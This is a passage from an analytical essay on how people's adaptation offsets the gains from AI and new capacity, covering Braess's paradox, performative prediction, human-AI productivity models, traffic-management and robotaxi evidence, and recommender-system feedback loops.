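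*A bottleneck model with shared autonomous vehicles* (2025) extends the paradox to self-driving taxis. In this model, the shared taxis make better use of a congested road than ordinary cars. When the road is widened, people in ordinary cars benefit more because they value their time more, and some taxi users switch to driving. If many people were using the taxis and fares only covered average costs, the loss of these efficient vehicles can outweigh the added capacity. An AI help desk could similarly draw people away from an online forum where customers answer each other's questions. As people leave, the forum's answers get slower, more people turn to the help desk, and the wait there can end up longer than it was originally.

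A new option can also slow everyone down without attracting any new users. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed this in 1968 with a network of four points (English translation in Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger 2005, *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*). Cars travel from A to Z through either B or C, and the time on each road depends on its traffic *x*, which we can read as thousands of cars per hour.

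| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| A to B, and C to Z | 10*x* |
| A to C, and B to Z | 50 + *x* |
| New road from B to C | 10 + *x* |

Suppose 6,000 cars an hour make the trip. Before the new road opens, half take each of the two old routes, and everyone takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes. When it opens, the first driver to try A–B–C–Z needs only 30 + 10 + 30 = 70 minutes. Others follow until 2,000 cars an hour use each of the three routes. The roads from A to B and from C to Z now carry 4,000 cars an hour each and take 40 minutes. The new route takes 40 + 12 + 40 = 92 minutes, and each old route takes 40 + 52 = 92 minutes. No driver can save time by switching, yet every trip takes nine minutes longer than before. Everyone would be better off if nobody used the new road, but then any driver could cut the trip to 70 minutes by taking it.

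Braess's formulas imply that the new road does harm only when traffic is between about 2,600 and 8,900 cars an hour. With 2,000 cars an hour, everyone uses the road and the trip drops from 61 minutes to 52. With 20,000, nobody uses it, so it makes no difference. The offset share isn't much use here, because the new road would save no time if all drivers kept to their old routes, so there is no fixed-behaviour gain to compare with.

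In *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand*, Levinson (2026) models drivers who can give up the trip when it gets too slow. In his main case, the new road lengthens the trip from 70.14 to 80.00 minutes, and traffic falls from 3,660 to 3,330 cars an hour. If all the original drivers had stayed, the trip would have taken about 86 minutes. Drivers' adaptation therefore causes the delay, when they change routes, and also reduces it, when they travel less. Levinson also tried 143 different demand curves, and the new road lengthened the trip in 97 of them. That doesn't tell us how common the paradox is on real roads, because he chose the range of curves and used Braess's network every time. Duranton and Turner set such cases aside as pathological.

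### When a model changes the data it is judged on

People respond to a system's predictions as well as to its speed. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their example is a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and so charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay and default more likely.

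Let *θ* stand for a model's parameters and *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) for its loss, meaning how wrong it is, on a case *Z*. Let *D*(*θ*) be the distribution of cases that people generate once the model is in use. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on those cases:

PR(*θ*) = E<sub>*Z*∼*D*(*θ*)</sub> *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)

The parameters appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the data. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all:

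*θ*<sub>PO</sub> = argmin<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>*Z*∼*D*(*θ*)</sub> *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)

A *performatively stable* model is the best one for the data that result from its own use:

*θ*<sub>PS</sub> = argmin<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>*Z*∼*D*(*θ*<sub>PS</sub>)</sub> *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)

Developers can find the optimal model only by comparing each candidate on the data that candidate would produce. They can check that a model is stable by comparing all the candidates on the data that model has already produced.

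When the data shift, the usual remedy is to retrain:

*θ*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = argmin<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>*Z*∼*D*(*θ*<sub>*t*</sub>)</sub> *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)

Each round of retraining finds the best model for the latest data, without accounting for how a different model would change that data. If the process settles, it has reached a stable model, because retraining returns the same parameters. Another model may still have a lower loss on the data that would result from deploying it, but retraining doesn't compare models on that basis.

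Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which we adapt here to loans. A lender has two equally large groups of applicants. Before it makes any predictions, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group default. Suppose that every five percentage points a prediction is above 50% add one point to the group's starting default rate, and every five points below 50% subtract one. The lender first predicts 70% for the risky group, and the rate rises to 74%. It retrains and predicts 74%, and the rate rises to 74.8%. With further retraining, prediction and outcome meet at 75%. The model is then stable, with an average squared error of 0.188.

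The optimal model predicts an 83% default rate for the risky group, although only 77% of them then default. Its error is slightly lower, at 0.183, because exaggerated predictions push the two groups' default rates further apart and make their behaviour easier to predict. It is therefore better by the lender's chosen measure but worse for risky applicants, because more of them default.

Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if *εβ*/*γ* is below 1. Here *ε* measures how far the data shift when the parameters change, *β* how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and *γ* how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. The daily swings at the help desk die out for the same reason when *ms* is below 1.

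Above that limit, retraining can go back and forth forever. For example, an app might forecast the chance of a traffic jam on a bridge. If the forecast is 50% or more, drivers stay away and there is no jam. If it is lower, they all come and cause one. If developers retrain the app each day on the previous day's traffic, its forecast will alternate between 100% and 0%, and it will be wrong every day. A forecast of 50% has the lowest error, but retraining would change any forecast, including that one.

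The distinction matters less if people react only weakly. Under similar conditions, a stable model is at most 2*L*<sub>*z*</sub>*ε*/*γ* from an optimal one, where *L*<sub>*z*</sub> measures how much the loss depends on the data. But developers often don't know *ε* in advance, and *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) warns that stable models may then be poor substitutes for optimal ones. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, give the first algorithm with a proof that it reaches the optimum. Unlike ordinary retraining, it accounts for how the data change with the model.

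Work since then has mostly made stability easier to achieve. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reports a proof from the same year that finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete when people react strongly, which means computer scientists believe the problem has no efficient general solution. Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by choosing at random among several models.

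Farina and Perdomo start from any *no-regret* algorithm, which is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the loss of the best single model, chosen in hindsight for the same data. They prove that if developers run such an algorithm for *T* rounds and then pick at random among the *T* models it produced, the mixture is stable to within Regret(*T*)/*T*. They assume nothing about how people respond. In the bridge example, developers could retrain on all past days instead of only the last one. The forecasts would then hover around 50%, and a random mixture of them would be close to stable.

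Sudden reactions of this kind also occur in practice. Schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools that pupils just below such a cutoff graduate more often than those just above it. Earlier proofs required people's behaviour to change smoothly with the model, so they didn't cover such cases.

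Even so, a stable mixture can be far from optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that developers who keep retraining have a non-optimal model in use the whole time. The original theory also assumes an immediate response, so that the same model always produces the same data, which isn't true of drivers who take years to move house. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on every model used so far, which is more realistic for slow adaptation.

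### When better AI leads to less effort

People can also adapt by trying less hard. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model a worker with skill *s* who gets AI assistance *a* and chooses an effort *e*. The total input to the task is

*x* = *e* + *h*(*s*, *a*)

where *h* rises with both skill and assistance. Output *p*(*x*) rises with input, but each extra unit adds no more than the one before. Effort costs the worker *γ* per unit, so the worker chooses *e* to maximise *p*(*x*) − *γe*. There is a level of input, *x*\*, beyond which more effort isn't worth the cost. The worker makes up the difference between *x*\* and *h*(*s*, *a*), or does nothing if skill and AI already reach *x*\* without any effort.

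Better AI therefore replaces effort at first and adds nothing to output. As long as the worker still makes some effort, total input stays at *x*\*, and the offset share for output is 1. The worker still benefits by getting the same result with less work. Output rises once the AI and the worker's skill together exceed *x*\*. Output can't fall in this basic version, but Aouad and colleagues find that it can if workers lose skill or the AI is unreliable.

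#### Skill loss

Suppose workers gain skill at a rate that rises with effort, and lose it at a constant rate. Better AI reduces effort, so fewer workers are skilled in the long run. Workers at each skill level produce at least as much as before, but average output can still fall because more of them are at the lower level. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

In a small example of the pattern, *h* = *s* + *a*, output is 10√*x*, and the cost of effort is set so that *x*\* is 4. Workers have *s* = 0 when unskilled and *s* = 5 when skilled. They become skilled at a rate of 0.1 + 0.5*e* per year and lose their skill at a rate of 1 per year.

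| AI assistance (*a*) | Effort of unskilled workers | Share who are skilled in the long run | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 68% | 21.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 52% | 23.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 9% | 20.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 9% | 25.3 |

Moderate assistance raises output. At *a* = 4, unskilled workers have stopped trying, few of them become skilled, and output is lower than with no AI. Beyond that point there is little skill left to lose, so further improvements raise output again. A company that tested a change from *a* = 0 to *a* = 4 before anyone's skills had changed would measure a rise in output from 21.6 to 26.8.

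Aouad and colleagues prove that output falls over some range if two conditions hold. Skill must fade fast enough, and what they call the *semi-elasticity gap* must be positive. With two skill levels and *h* = *s* + *a*, the gap is

Δ = *λ*′(0)/*λ*(0) − *p*′(*x*<sub>2</sub>) / (*p*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) − *p*(*x*\*))

where *x*<sub>2</sub> is the skilled worker's input at the point where unskilled workers stop making an effort, and a prime marks a rate of change. The first term is the percentage drop in the rate of learning when the AI improves slightly. The second is the percentage increase in how much more a skilled worker produces than an unskilled one. If learning suffers more than the skilled worker's advantage grows, Δ is positive.

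This makes the paradox more likely for advanced or newly learned skills, which people forget quickly, than for basic ones such as reading. It disappears if learning doesn't depend on effort. The experiments on effort and skill give more direct evidence than the model does about whether a given job meets the conditions.

#### Unreliable AI

Output can fall even if skills never change. Suppose the AI works with probability *q* and otherwise gives no help, and the worker must choose how much effort to make before seeing whether it works. Output equals input up to a maximum of 1, and a full unit of effort lowers the worker's payoff by 0.2. Without AI, an unskilled worker does the whole task, and output is 1.

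Now the worker gets an AI system that does half the task and works 90% of the time. The worker does only the other half. Output is 1 when the AI works and 0.5 when it fails, an average of 0.95. If the AI improves so that it can do the whole task, still 90% of the time, the worker does nothing and average output falls to 0.9, so the employer, or whoever relies on the work, gets less. The worker's choice is sensible, because doing the task anyway would raise expected output by 0.1 but require 0.2 in effort.

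Greater reliability can have the same effect. If the AI worked only 70% of the time, the worker wouldn't trust it and would do the whole task, so output would be 1. Raising reliability from 70% to 90% therefore reduces output, and only a further rise to 100% restores it.

The general condition concerns the rate at which the value of extra input fades:

*A*(*x*) = −*p*″(*x*)/*p*′(*x*)

If *A* increases with *x*, returns diminish increasingly fast, and making the AI more capable at first lowers output. If *A* decreases, as it does when output follows a logarithmic curve, a more capable AI always raises output. Tasks with a ceiling are close to the harmful case. Once a form is complete and correct, more input adds nothing, so a better AI helps little when it works, but when the AI fails, the missing effort reduces output a lot. Economists usually assume a decreasing *A* when they study people's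 attitudes to risk, but Aouad and colleagues argue that an increasing *A* is more natural in production. They give examples of standard production formulas that allow it, but no measurements from actual jobs.

The assumption that workers commit to an effort level in advance matters just as much. The paradox would disappear if they could check the AI's output perfectly before deciding how much to do, but it remains when checking is imperfect.

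Differences in how well workers can check the AI's work can also split a workforce. Skilled workers who notice that the AI has failed step in, which keeps them skilled, while unskilled workers who can't tell trust it every time and learn little. Aouad and colleagues show that workers can then end up in two groups, one highly skilled and one barely skilled, with so few in between that an average across the workforce would hide the split.

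The two paradoxes don't depend on workers being short-sighted. Aouad and colleagues find that output can still fall when workers plan ahead for the effect on their own skills. A weaker form of the result holds when each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last. They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, but they choose functions to make it so, and the proof is therefore weak evidence of the loss's usual size.

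## Simulations and field results for AI that manages traffic

The models show how adaptation could erase a gain, but not how often it does. Software that manages traffic is a useful test because it works on the same crowded roads as the highway studies. It suggests routes, times traffic lights and increasingly drives the cars. Most of the published gains come from simulations or short comparisons before and after a change. Some of the most direct evidence that people would travel more if software drove their cars comes from experiments with human chauffeurs.

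### Navigation apps in three Italian cities

A navigation app gives each driver a fast route, but drivers who all get the same advice may slow each other down. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues simulated this for the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (2024). They used SUMO, an open-source program that simulates individual vehicles on a street network, including queues at traffic lights. They took the pattern of trips from GPS records of a small sample of cars, and the routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom settings (fastest, shortest and eco-friendly).

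For each service, Cornacchia and colleagues raised the share of drivers who follow its advice from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. At each step they ran the simulation ten times, each with a different random selection of followers. The other drivers took the fastest route with random errors, to imitate people who know the city imperfectly.

In light traffic, the apps mostly helped. At full adoption, they cut carbon dioxide (CO<sub>2</sub>) emissions by 7–11% in Milan and 2–5% in Florence, while in Rome the results ranged from a 4% cut to a 2% rise. In heavy traffic, the results depended much more on how many drivers used the apps.

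| City | CO<sub>2</sub> emissions in heavy traffic, compared with no adoption |
|---|---|
| Florence | Largest cut at 70–80% adoption, smaller beyond that |
| Milan, Google Maps and TomTom | 19–22% lower at full adoption |
| Milan, Mapbox and Bing Maps | About 12% lower at 60–70% adoption, with a smaller cut beyond that |
| Rome | About 3% lower on average at each service's best adoption rate, which ranged from 20% to 70%. At high adoption, Bing Maps ended 9.1% higher, Mapbox 4.6%, Google Maps 2.2% and TomTom's fastest setting 0.5% |

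In Milan, most of the services still cut emissions by about a fifth when everyone used them. Cornacchia and colleagues conclude that the benefits of most services disappear somewhere beyond 60–80% adoption, which is too broad a claim for that city.

The differences between cities seem to depend on where the apps send people. At full adoption, drivers used 4–14% fewer road segments and crowded onto highways and main roads. In Florence, many moved to a main road that had been only moderately busy, while in Rome they moved to roads that were already full. Cornacchia and colleagues also ran the simulation on an artificial grid. With a single stream of cars, emissions kept falling even as the routes converged, but with two streams that crossed in the middle, they levelled off. Convergence therefore seems to cause harm mainly where streams of traffic interfere with each other. TomTom's eco-friendly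 setting followed the same pattern, so choosing a greener route for each driver doesn't solve the problem.

The simulated drivers make the same trips at every adoption rate. None of them drives more or gives up the train because the app has made driving easier. The losses therefore come entirely from rerouting, as in Braess's paradox, and any induced trips would add to these losses. This matters most for Milan, where the large remaining gain could attract more traffic.

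Cornacchia and colleagues think they probably underestimate the harm, because real apps and drivers keep reacting to each other. They could instead have overestimated it, because they asked each service for routes under typical traffic conditions, so the routes didn't account for jams that the simulated users caused. A live app would send some drivers around those jams.

Other simulations differ on the size of the gain and even its direction. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021), a study by Google researchers, found that the app's users in Salt Lake City saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their emissions. These figures cover only users, so other drivers' travel times and emissions could still have risen. The traffic data came from the pandemic, when roads were emptier. Arora and colleagues expected larger savings once congestion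 returned, but the Italian results suggest that whether that happens depends on how many people use the app.

*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a simulation in which emissions fell at around 50% adoption but rose at both low and high adoption. In another simulation, emissions fell by up to 10% when 90% of drivers followed eco-friendly routes through congested traffic. Some of this disagreement may come from what each simulation assumes about drivers without an app, because almost any advice will look good if those drivers choose poor routes.

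### Traffic lights

Better signal timing works more like a new lane, because it lets more cars through a junction in the same time. Google's Green Light project uses driving data from Google Maps to model junctions and recommend new timings, which a city's engineers can apply in minutes. *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI* (Matias, 2023) reported early figures suggesting that the new timings could cut stops by as much as 30% and emissions at intersections by as much as 10%. The system was then running at 70 intersections in 12 cities.

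The figure for stops comes from comparing traffic before and after Google's tests in 2022 and 2023. The emissions figure comes from a model that treats all traffic as a single type of fuel-burning vehicle. Matias doesn't mention extra traffic. Unlike a simulation with fixed trips, a before-and-after comparison would include any drivers who had already responded to the new timings. But the road studies suggest that much of the response takes years, and Matias says engineers can see results within weeks.

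By May 2025 the project had reached 18 cities, including Boston, where it covered 114 intersections. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) still described the results as "early numbers". Google also sends cities reports on how many stops drivers have saved at an intersection over time. If that number is a total rather than an average per car, extra traffic would make the savings look larger.

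Beijing's Tongzhou district uses AI to coordinate traffic signals across whole areas. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, reports in *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)* that after the system went live, average speed on major roads rose 15.6% and average travel time fell 32.5%. Over a fixed distance, that rise in speed would shorten a trip by only 13.5%, so the two figures probably describe different roads or trips. The system also diverts traffic around the edge of the area at peak hours, which may have moved some of the delay elsewhere.

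The largest projected saving comes from a simulation that Wu, Ding and Lin published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. They modelled adaptive signals, which adjust to current traffic, in China's 100 most congested cities. Critchley (2025) reports in *How Big Data Could Reduce Traffic Carbon Emissions* that simulated trips took 11% less time at peak hours and 8% less off-peak, which would save 31.73 million tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> a year. The signals would cost about $1.5 billion a year and bring benefits worth $31.8 billion. Critchley mentions no allowance for people driving more once the signals improve.

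### What extra traffic would do to the Chinese saving

If the 11% is the effect with drivers' behaviour held fixed, the road studies allow a rough estimate of how much of it would remain once drivers adapt. Suppose the new timings act like enough extra road capacity to cut trip times by 11% at the old level of traffic. If each 1% of added capacity attracts *ρ*% more driving, trip times settle at 0.89<sup>1−*ρ*</sup> of their original level.

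American data on major urban roads other than interstates suggest a *ρ* of 0.67 to 0.89, while European cities with tolls on every highway have about 0.3. We can also estimate driving and emissions if we assume that trip times are proportional to traffic per unit of capacity, and that emissions per kilometre are proportional to trip times.

| Elasticity (*ρ*) | Peak trip time | Distance driven | CO<sub>2</sub> from peak driving |
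|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11% | no change | −11% |
| 0.3 | −7.8% | +3.6% | −4.5% |
| 0.67 | −3.8% | +8.1% | +4.0% |
| 0.89 | −1.3% | +10.9% | +9.5% |

On the American figures, drivers would keep between an eighth and a third of the time saving. The emissions saving is easier to lose, because emissions are measured as a total, not as an average per trip. In this calculation, emissions rise above their original level if *ρ* is above 0.5.

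The emissions column is much less reliable than the trip-time column. At nearly full junctions, a little more traffic can add a lot of delay, so an 11% time saving is equivalent to less new capacity and attracts fewer cars. For example, if 1% more traffic lengthened trips by 2%, emissions at a *ρ* of 0.67 would end up about where they started.

The elasticities may also be too high for this case, because they include traffic from people who moved to the city. If 100 cities improved their signals together, many of those moves would cancel out. Extra traffic would probably eventually remove well over half of the time saving on congested, toll-free streets, but we can't say whether total emissions would rise or fall.

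City governments might also use up the gain. Critchley suggests that adaptive signals could let cities lift long-standing traffic restrictions without increasing congestion. Trip times would then stay about the same, and the benefit would go to the people who could now drive.

### Chauffeurs in place of self-driving cars

A self-driving car could make people travel more even if it were no faster. Its owner could read on the way to work, someone who can't drive could go out alone, and the car could run errands with no one inside. Researchers used to study this by asking people how they would travel if they had such a car. Jalopnik's *Zombie Miles And Napa Weekends* describes an alternative tried by Mustapha Harb, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues. They gave people a chauffeur, who takes over the driving much as a self-driving car would.

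In their 2018 pilot, *Projecting travelers into a world of self driving vehicles*, Harb's team studied 13 participants from the San Francisco Bay Area, drawn from millennials, families and retirees. Each household got 60 free hours of chauffeur service within seven days. The team tracked the participants during that week, the week before and the week after. Car travel rose considerably during the chauffeur week, with more evening and long-distance trips, and the chauffeurs drove much of the distance alone.

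*Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, Malik and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 43 households around Sacramento. Thirty-four had a chauffeur for one week and nine for two, again for 60 hours a week. Their vehicles travelled 60% farther. More than half of the increase came from trips with only the chauffeur aboard, such as errands or drives home to avoid parking fees. The households made 70% fewer trips by public transport, 55% fewer by ride-hailing (services such as Uber), 38% fewer by bicycle and 10% fewer on foot.

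The increase was 121% in households with retirees and 137% in those that had driven least. Older and disabled participants said the service improved their lives, for example by letting them travel at night. For them, the additional travel was a large part of the benefit.

The 60% is not a reliable forecast, because the experiment biases it in both directions. The chauffeur was free, whereas a self-driving car would cost money. People who have a chauffeur for only a week may save up errands for that week, and some of the enthusiasm may be novelty. Nine households had a second week, which is too few to tell whether the change would last. Other features of the experiment make the figure too low. Nobody moves farther from work because of a week with a chauffeur, and some people may hesitate to send a person on trivial errands.

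The experiment's 43 households were too few to congest a city's roads, so it shows how much more people would drive at current traffic speeds, which is only one of the quantities that determine the equilibrium effect. If everyone had a self-driving car, congestion would discourage some trips, but it would do less to limit empty ones, because no passenger would be losing time. In a policy brief on the experiment, Harb, Walker and Malik (2021) suggest that regulators discourage or limit empty trips before self-driving cars become common.

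Reviews of the wider literature give a much smaller number. *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington combined 195 estimates from 26 articles and found an average increase of 5.95% in vehicle miles, with a smaller increase for shared vehicles. The two results may be compatible, because if one household in ten had a self-driving car and drove 60% more, total household driving would rise by about 6%. The 5.95% is an average of research estimates, not a measurement of traffic.

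### Robotaxis and empty miles

Robotaxis now provide evidence from real streets. In *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim (2026) analysed the trip and mileage reports that Waymo must file with the state of California, from August 2023, when its commercial service began, to December 2025. The cars drove 86.3 million miles for 13.8 million trips and had a passenger aboard for about 54% of that distance. The share started at 36% and levelled off at 55–57% from mid-2025.

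The share of Waymo's miles driven with passengers has since fallen again. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, 18% more than in the quarter before, while the number of rides fell by 3%. The cars were empty for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo was preparing to serve new areas, and that a pause in freeway service had left cars badly placed, so passengers don't seem to be the main cause. Zoox, a smaller robotaxi company, drove an even higher share of its miles empty, 55–57% in May and June 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Operating activity*.

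Human ride-hailing drivers also cover a lot of distance without passengers. *How Much Ridehail Travel Is Deadheading?* (Young, Allen and Wang, 2026) estimates that about a third of the distance they drove in Toronto in 2025 was empty. Abdelhalim cites an earlier American estimate of over 40%. Waymo's empty share is therefore higher than Toronto's, but not clearly higher than that of American ride-hailing.

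Parking rules also affect how far robotaxis drive. *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (Hubbard, 2026) describes a simulation of 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. The cars drove about 565,000 kilometres a day when they couldn't wait at the curb between rides, and less when they could.

How much traffic robotaxis add depends on what their passengers would have done otherwise. At Waymo's latest share of empty miles, each mile with a passenger takes about 1.9 miles of driving. If the passenger would have driven that mile in a private car, the robotaxi adds about 0.9 miles of traffic. If they would have taken a ride-hailing car with Toronto's share of empty miles, it adds about 0.4. If they would have walked or stayed at home, all 1.9 miles are new. The public mileage data don't show how passengers would otherwise have travelled, so we can't use them to work out how much of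 this driving is induced.

A service can also attract trips by looking greener. For *Investigating the Effects of Eco-Friendly Service Options on Rebound Behavior in Ride-Hailing* (2026), Zeqiri, Rietzler and Rukzio asked 75 people online to choose between walking and ride-hailing for imaginary trips of half a mile to two miles. More of them chose the car when the app offered an eco-friendly ride with a simple leaf icon. Labels that translated the CO<sub>2</sub> into everyday terms or compared users with others had this effect only when the walk was longer than about 1.35 miles, and a label that awarded points had no detectable effect. Because the trips were imaginary, the results don't show how many walks such labels replace in practice.

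## Feedback loops in recommender systems and assistants trained on user reactions

Drivers change the traffic when they respond to better signals. Users' responses to a recommender system, the software that chooses what to show in a video feed or an online shop, also change the data its developers use to build the next version. The same is true of chatbots trained on users' ratings.

The loop, an instance of performative prediction, has four steps. The system scores the available items for each user and lists the highest-scoring ones first. The user watches some, skips others and perhaps clicks "like". Developers then train a new version to predict those reactions. Finally, they test it, often by checking how well it predicts past reactions left out of the training data. Someone who never sees jazz videos can't click on them, so the data contain no evidence that this person would enjoy jazz,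 and the new version probably won't show them jazz videos either.

Testing a recommender on recorded user reactions has the same weakness as training on them. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) point out in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* that such tests favour new systems that resemble the old one. If the old system promoted popular songs, people mostly clicked on popular songs. A new system that also promotes them will look accurate, even if listeners would have been happier with something else.

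### Do recommendations make people more alike?

Chaney and colleagues studied the loop in a simulation with 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items appeared at every step, and each user picked an item based partly on how much they expected to enjoy it and partly on how high the system ranked it. The researchers knew the simulated tastes, so they could compare ordinary recommenders with an ideal one that ranked items by how much each user would actually enjoy them.

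The similarity between two users was measured as the number of items both had chosen divided by the number that at least one had chosen. Two people who have each picked ten items, five of them the same, score 5/15, or a third. People with similar tastes should choose similar things, so the question was whether users became more alike than they did under the ideal system.

When the recommender was trained only once, users became slightly too similar for a while and then drifted back. Retraining it at every step on the latest choices made users more alike than under the ideal system, with no matching gain in enjoyment. This happened with all four ordinary methods, including one that just promoted popular items. The users who lost the most enjoyment tended to be those whose choices had converged the most. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data to allow for the recommender's influence reduced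 the similarity and raised enjoyment, so the damage seems to come from ignoring that influence.

The result depends on how one measures similarity. Chaney and colleagues compared each user with whoever the recommender currently considered most similar, which changed with each retraining. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) instead paired users by their true tastes, which stay the same. With that change, not every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did.

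More recent simulations start from real records. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used the purchase histories of Amazon customers. They found that the feedback loop made each person's purchases more varied but concentrated purchases as a whole on fewer popular items. A few months later, in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), they added music listening data, followed the simulated people over time, and largely withdrew the claim that each person's purchases became more varied. People who often took the system's suggestions ended up with more varied choices than those who rarely did, but everyone's choices narrowed over time under every recommender tested.

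It isn't clear how much of this narrowing the recommenders caused. How often the simulated people took suggestions mainly affected how varied their choices were to begin with, and had little effect on the trend. When they chose for themselves, 80% of their options were things that were already popular or that they had chosen before, which could narrow their choices without any recommender. According to the same paper, some experiments on live platforms found that recommendations broadened what individuals chose, while others found that they narrowed it.

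### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

One field experiment comes closer to showing the loop. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, it raised the ranking of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed.

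Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. After the campaign ended, total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted. The clips prompted these people to react, the system learned from this, and their feeds became more appealing. As evidence, they show that the mix of recommended videos changed lastingly, with gains concentrated in the kinds of video that celebrity fans already watched.

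The increase is convincing because the platform chose the users at random, but the explanation is less certain. Games gained the most, with their share of recommendations rising by about 4%, while celebrity entertainment gained 1.5% during the campaign and only 0.6% afterwards. That is odd if the system had mainly detected an interest in celebrities. People who stayed up late for a week may also have formed a habit, and the videos that appeal at 3 a.m. may differ from those that appeal at noon. To separate these explanations, the platform would have needed another group who saw the clips but whose recommender didn't learn from their reactions.

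That group would also have let us measure the fixed-behaviour effect. Without that measurement, we can't calculate an offset share, because nobody knows whether the reminders would have reduced late-night viewing if the recommender had stayed the same.

### People who steer their feeds

The simulated users react to what they see without thinking about what the system will do next, but many real users do think about it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after removing those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways.

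Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The researchers told half of them that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, they told a third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another third that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no hint. The songs were random for everyone, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what people believed about the algorithm.

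| Comparison | Average difference per session |
|---|---|
| Told that likes count, compared with no hint | 2.9 more likes and dislikes |
| Told that listening time counts, compared with no hint | 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes |
| Promised recommendations, compared with no promise | 3.6 more likes and dislikes, 3.0 more skips within five seconds, 6.9 more clicks on other controls |

A sentence or two of instructions had large effects. People who heard that likes count rated 11.7 songs on average, and people who heard that listening time counts rated 6.4. Participants over 35 responded much as younger ones did, but the younger ones relied more on quick skips.

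One objection is that participants simply did what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the promise of recommendations changed behaviour even though it didn't mention any particular action. That is a good answer for the promise, but a weaker one for the hints. If people used the hints to get better recommendations, the hints should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations. The study found no clear sign of this, so some participants may just have been cooperative.

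Afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants ever try to "talk" to the algorithms they use in daily life, or hide things from them. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted more punk. Others avoid liking songs they enjoy so that similar ones don't fill their feed, or open videos in a private window.

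Some people also try to change what others see. In a survey of 100 people reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided something for that reason. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes TikTok users who follow and share certain accounts to stop the platform from suppressing posts by marginalised groups.

#### Why clicks become a worse record of taste

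Suppose a listener hears 200 songs and enjoys 60 of them. At first they press "like" on 36 of those 60 and on 7 of the other 140, so 84% of their likes mark a song they enjoyed. Once they work out how the app uses likes, they start liking mediocre songs by favourite bands and stop liking good songs from genres they don't want more of. Now they press "like" on 24 of the songs they enjoy and 28 of the others. The app records 21% more likes, but only 46% of them mark a song the listener enjoyed.

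Users' adaptation can mislead a company that compares two versions of its recommender. Cen and colleagues give the example of a new algorithm whose suggestions people like less, so they click "like" more often to get better ones. The company sees more engagement and launches the new algorithm. The old data are also unreliable, because people produced them while trying to steer a different algorithm.

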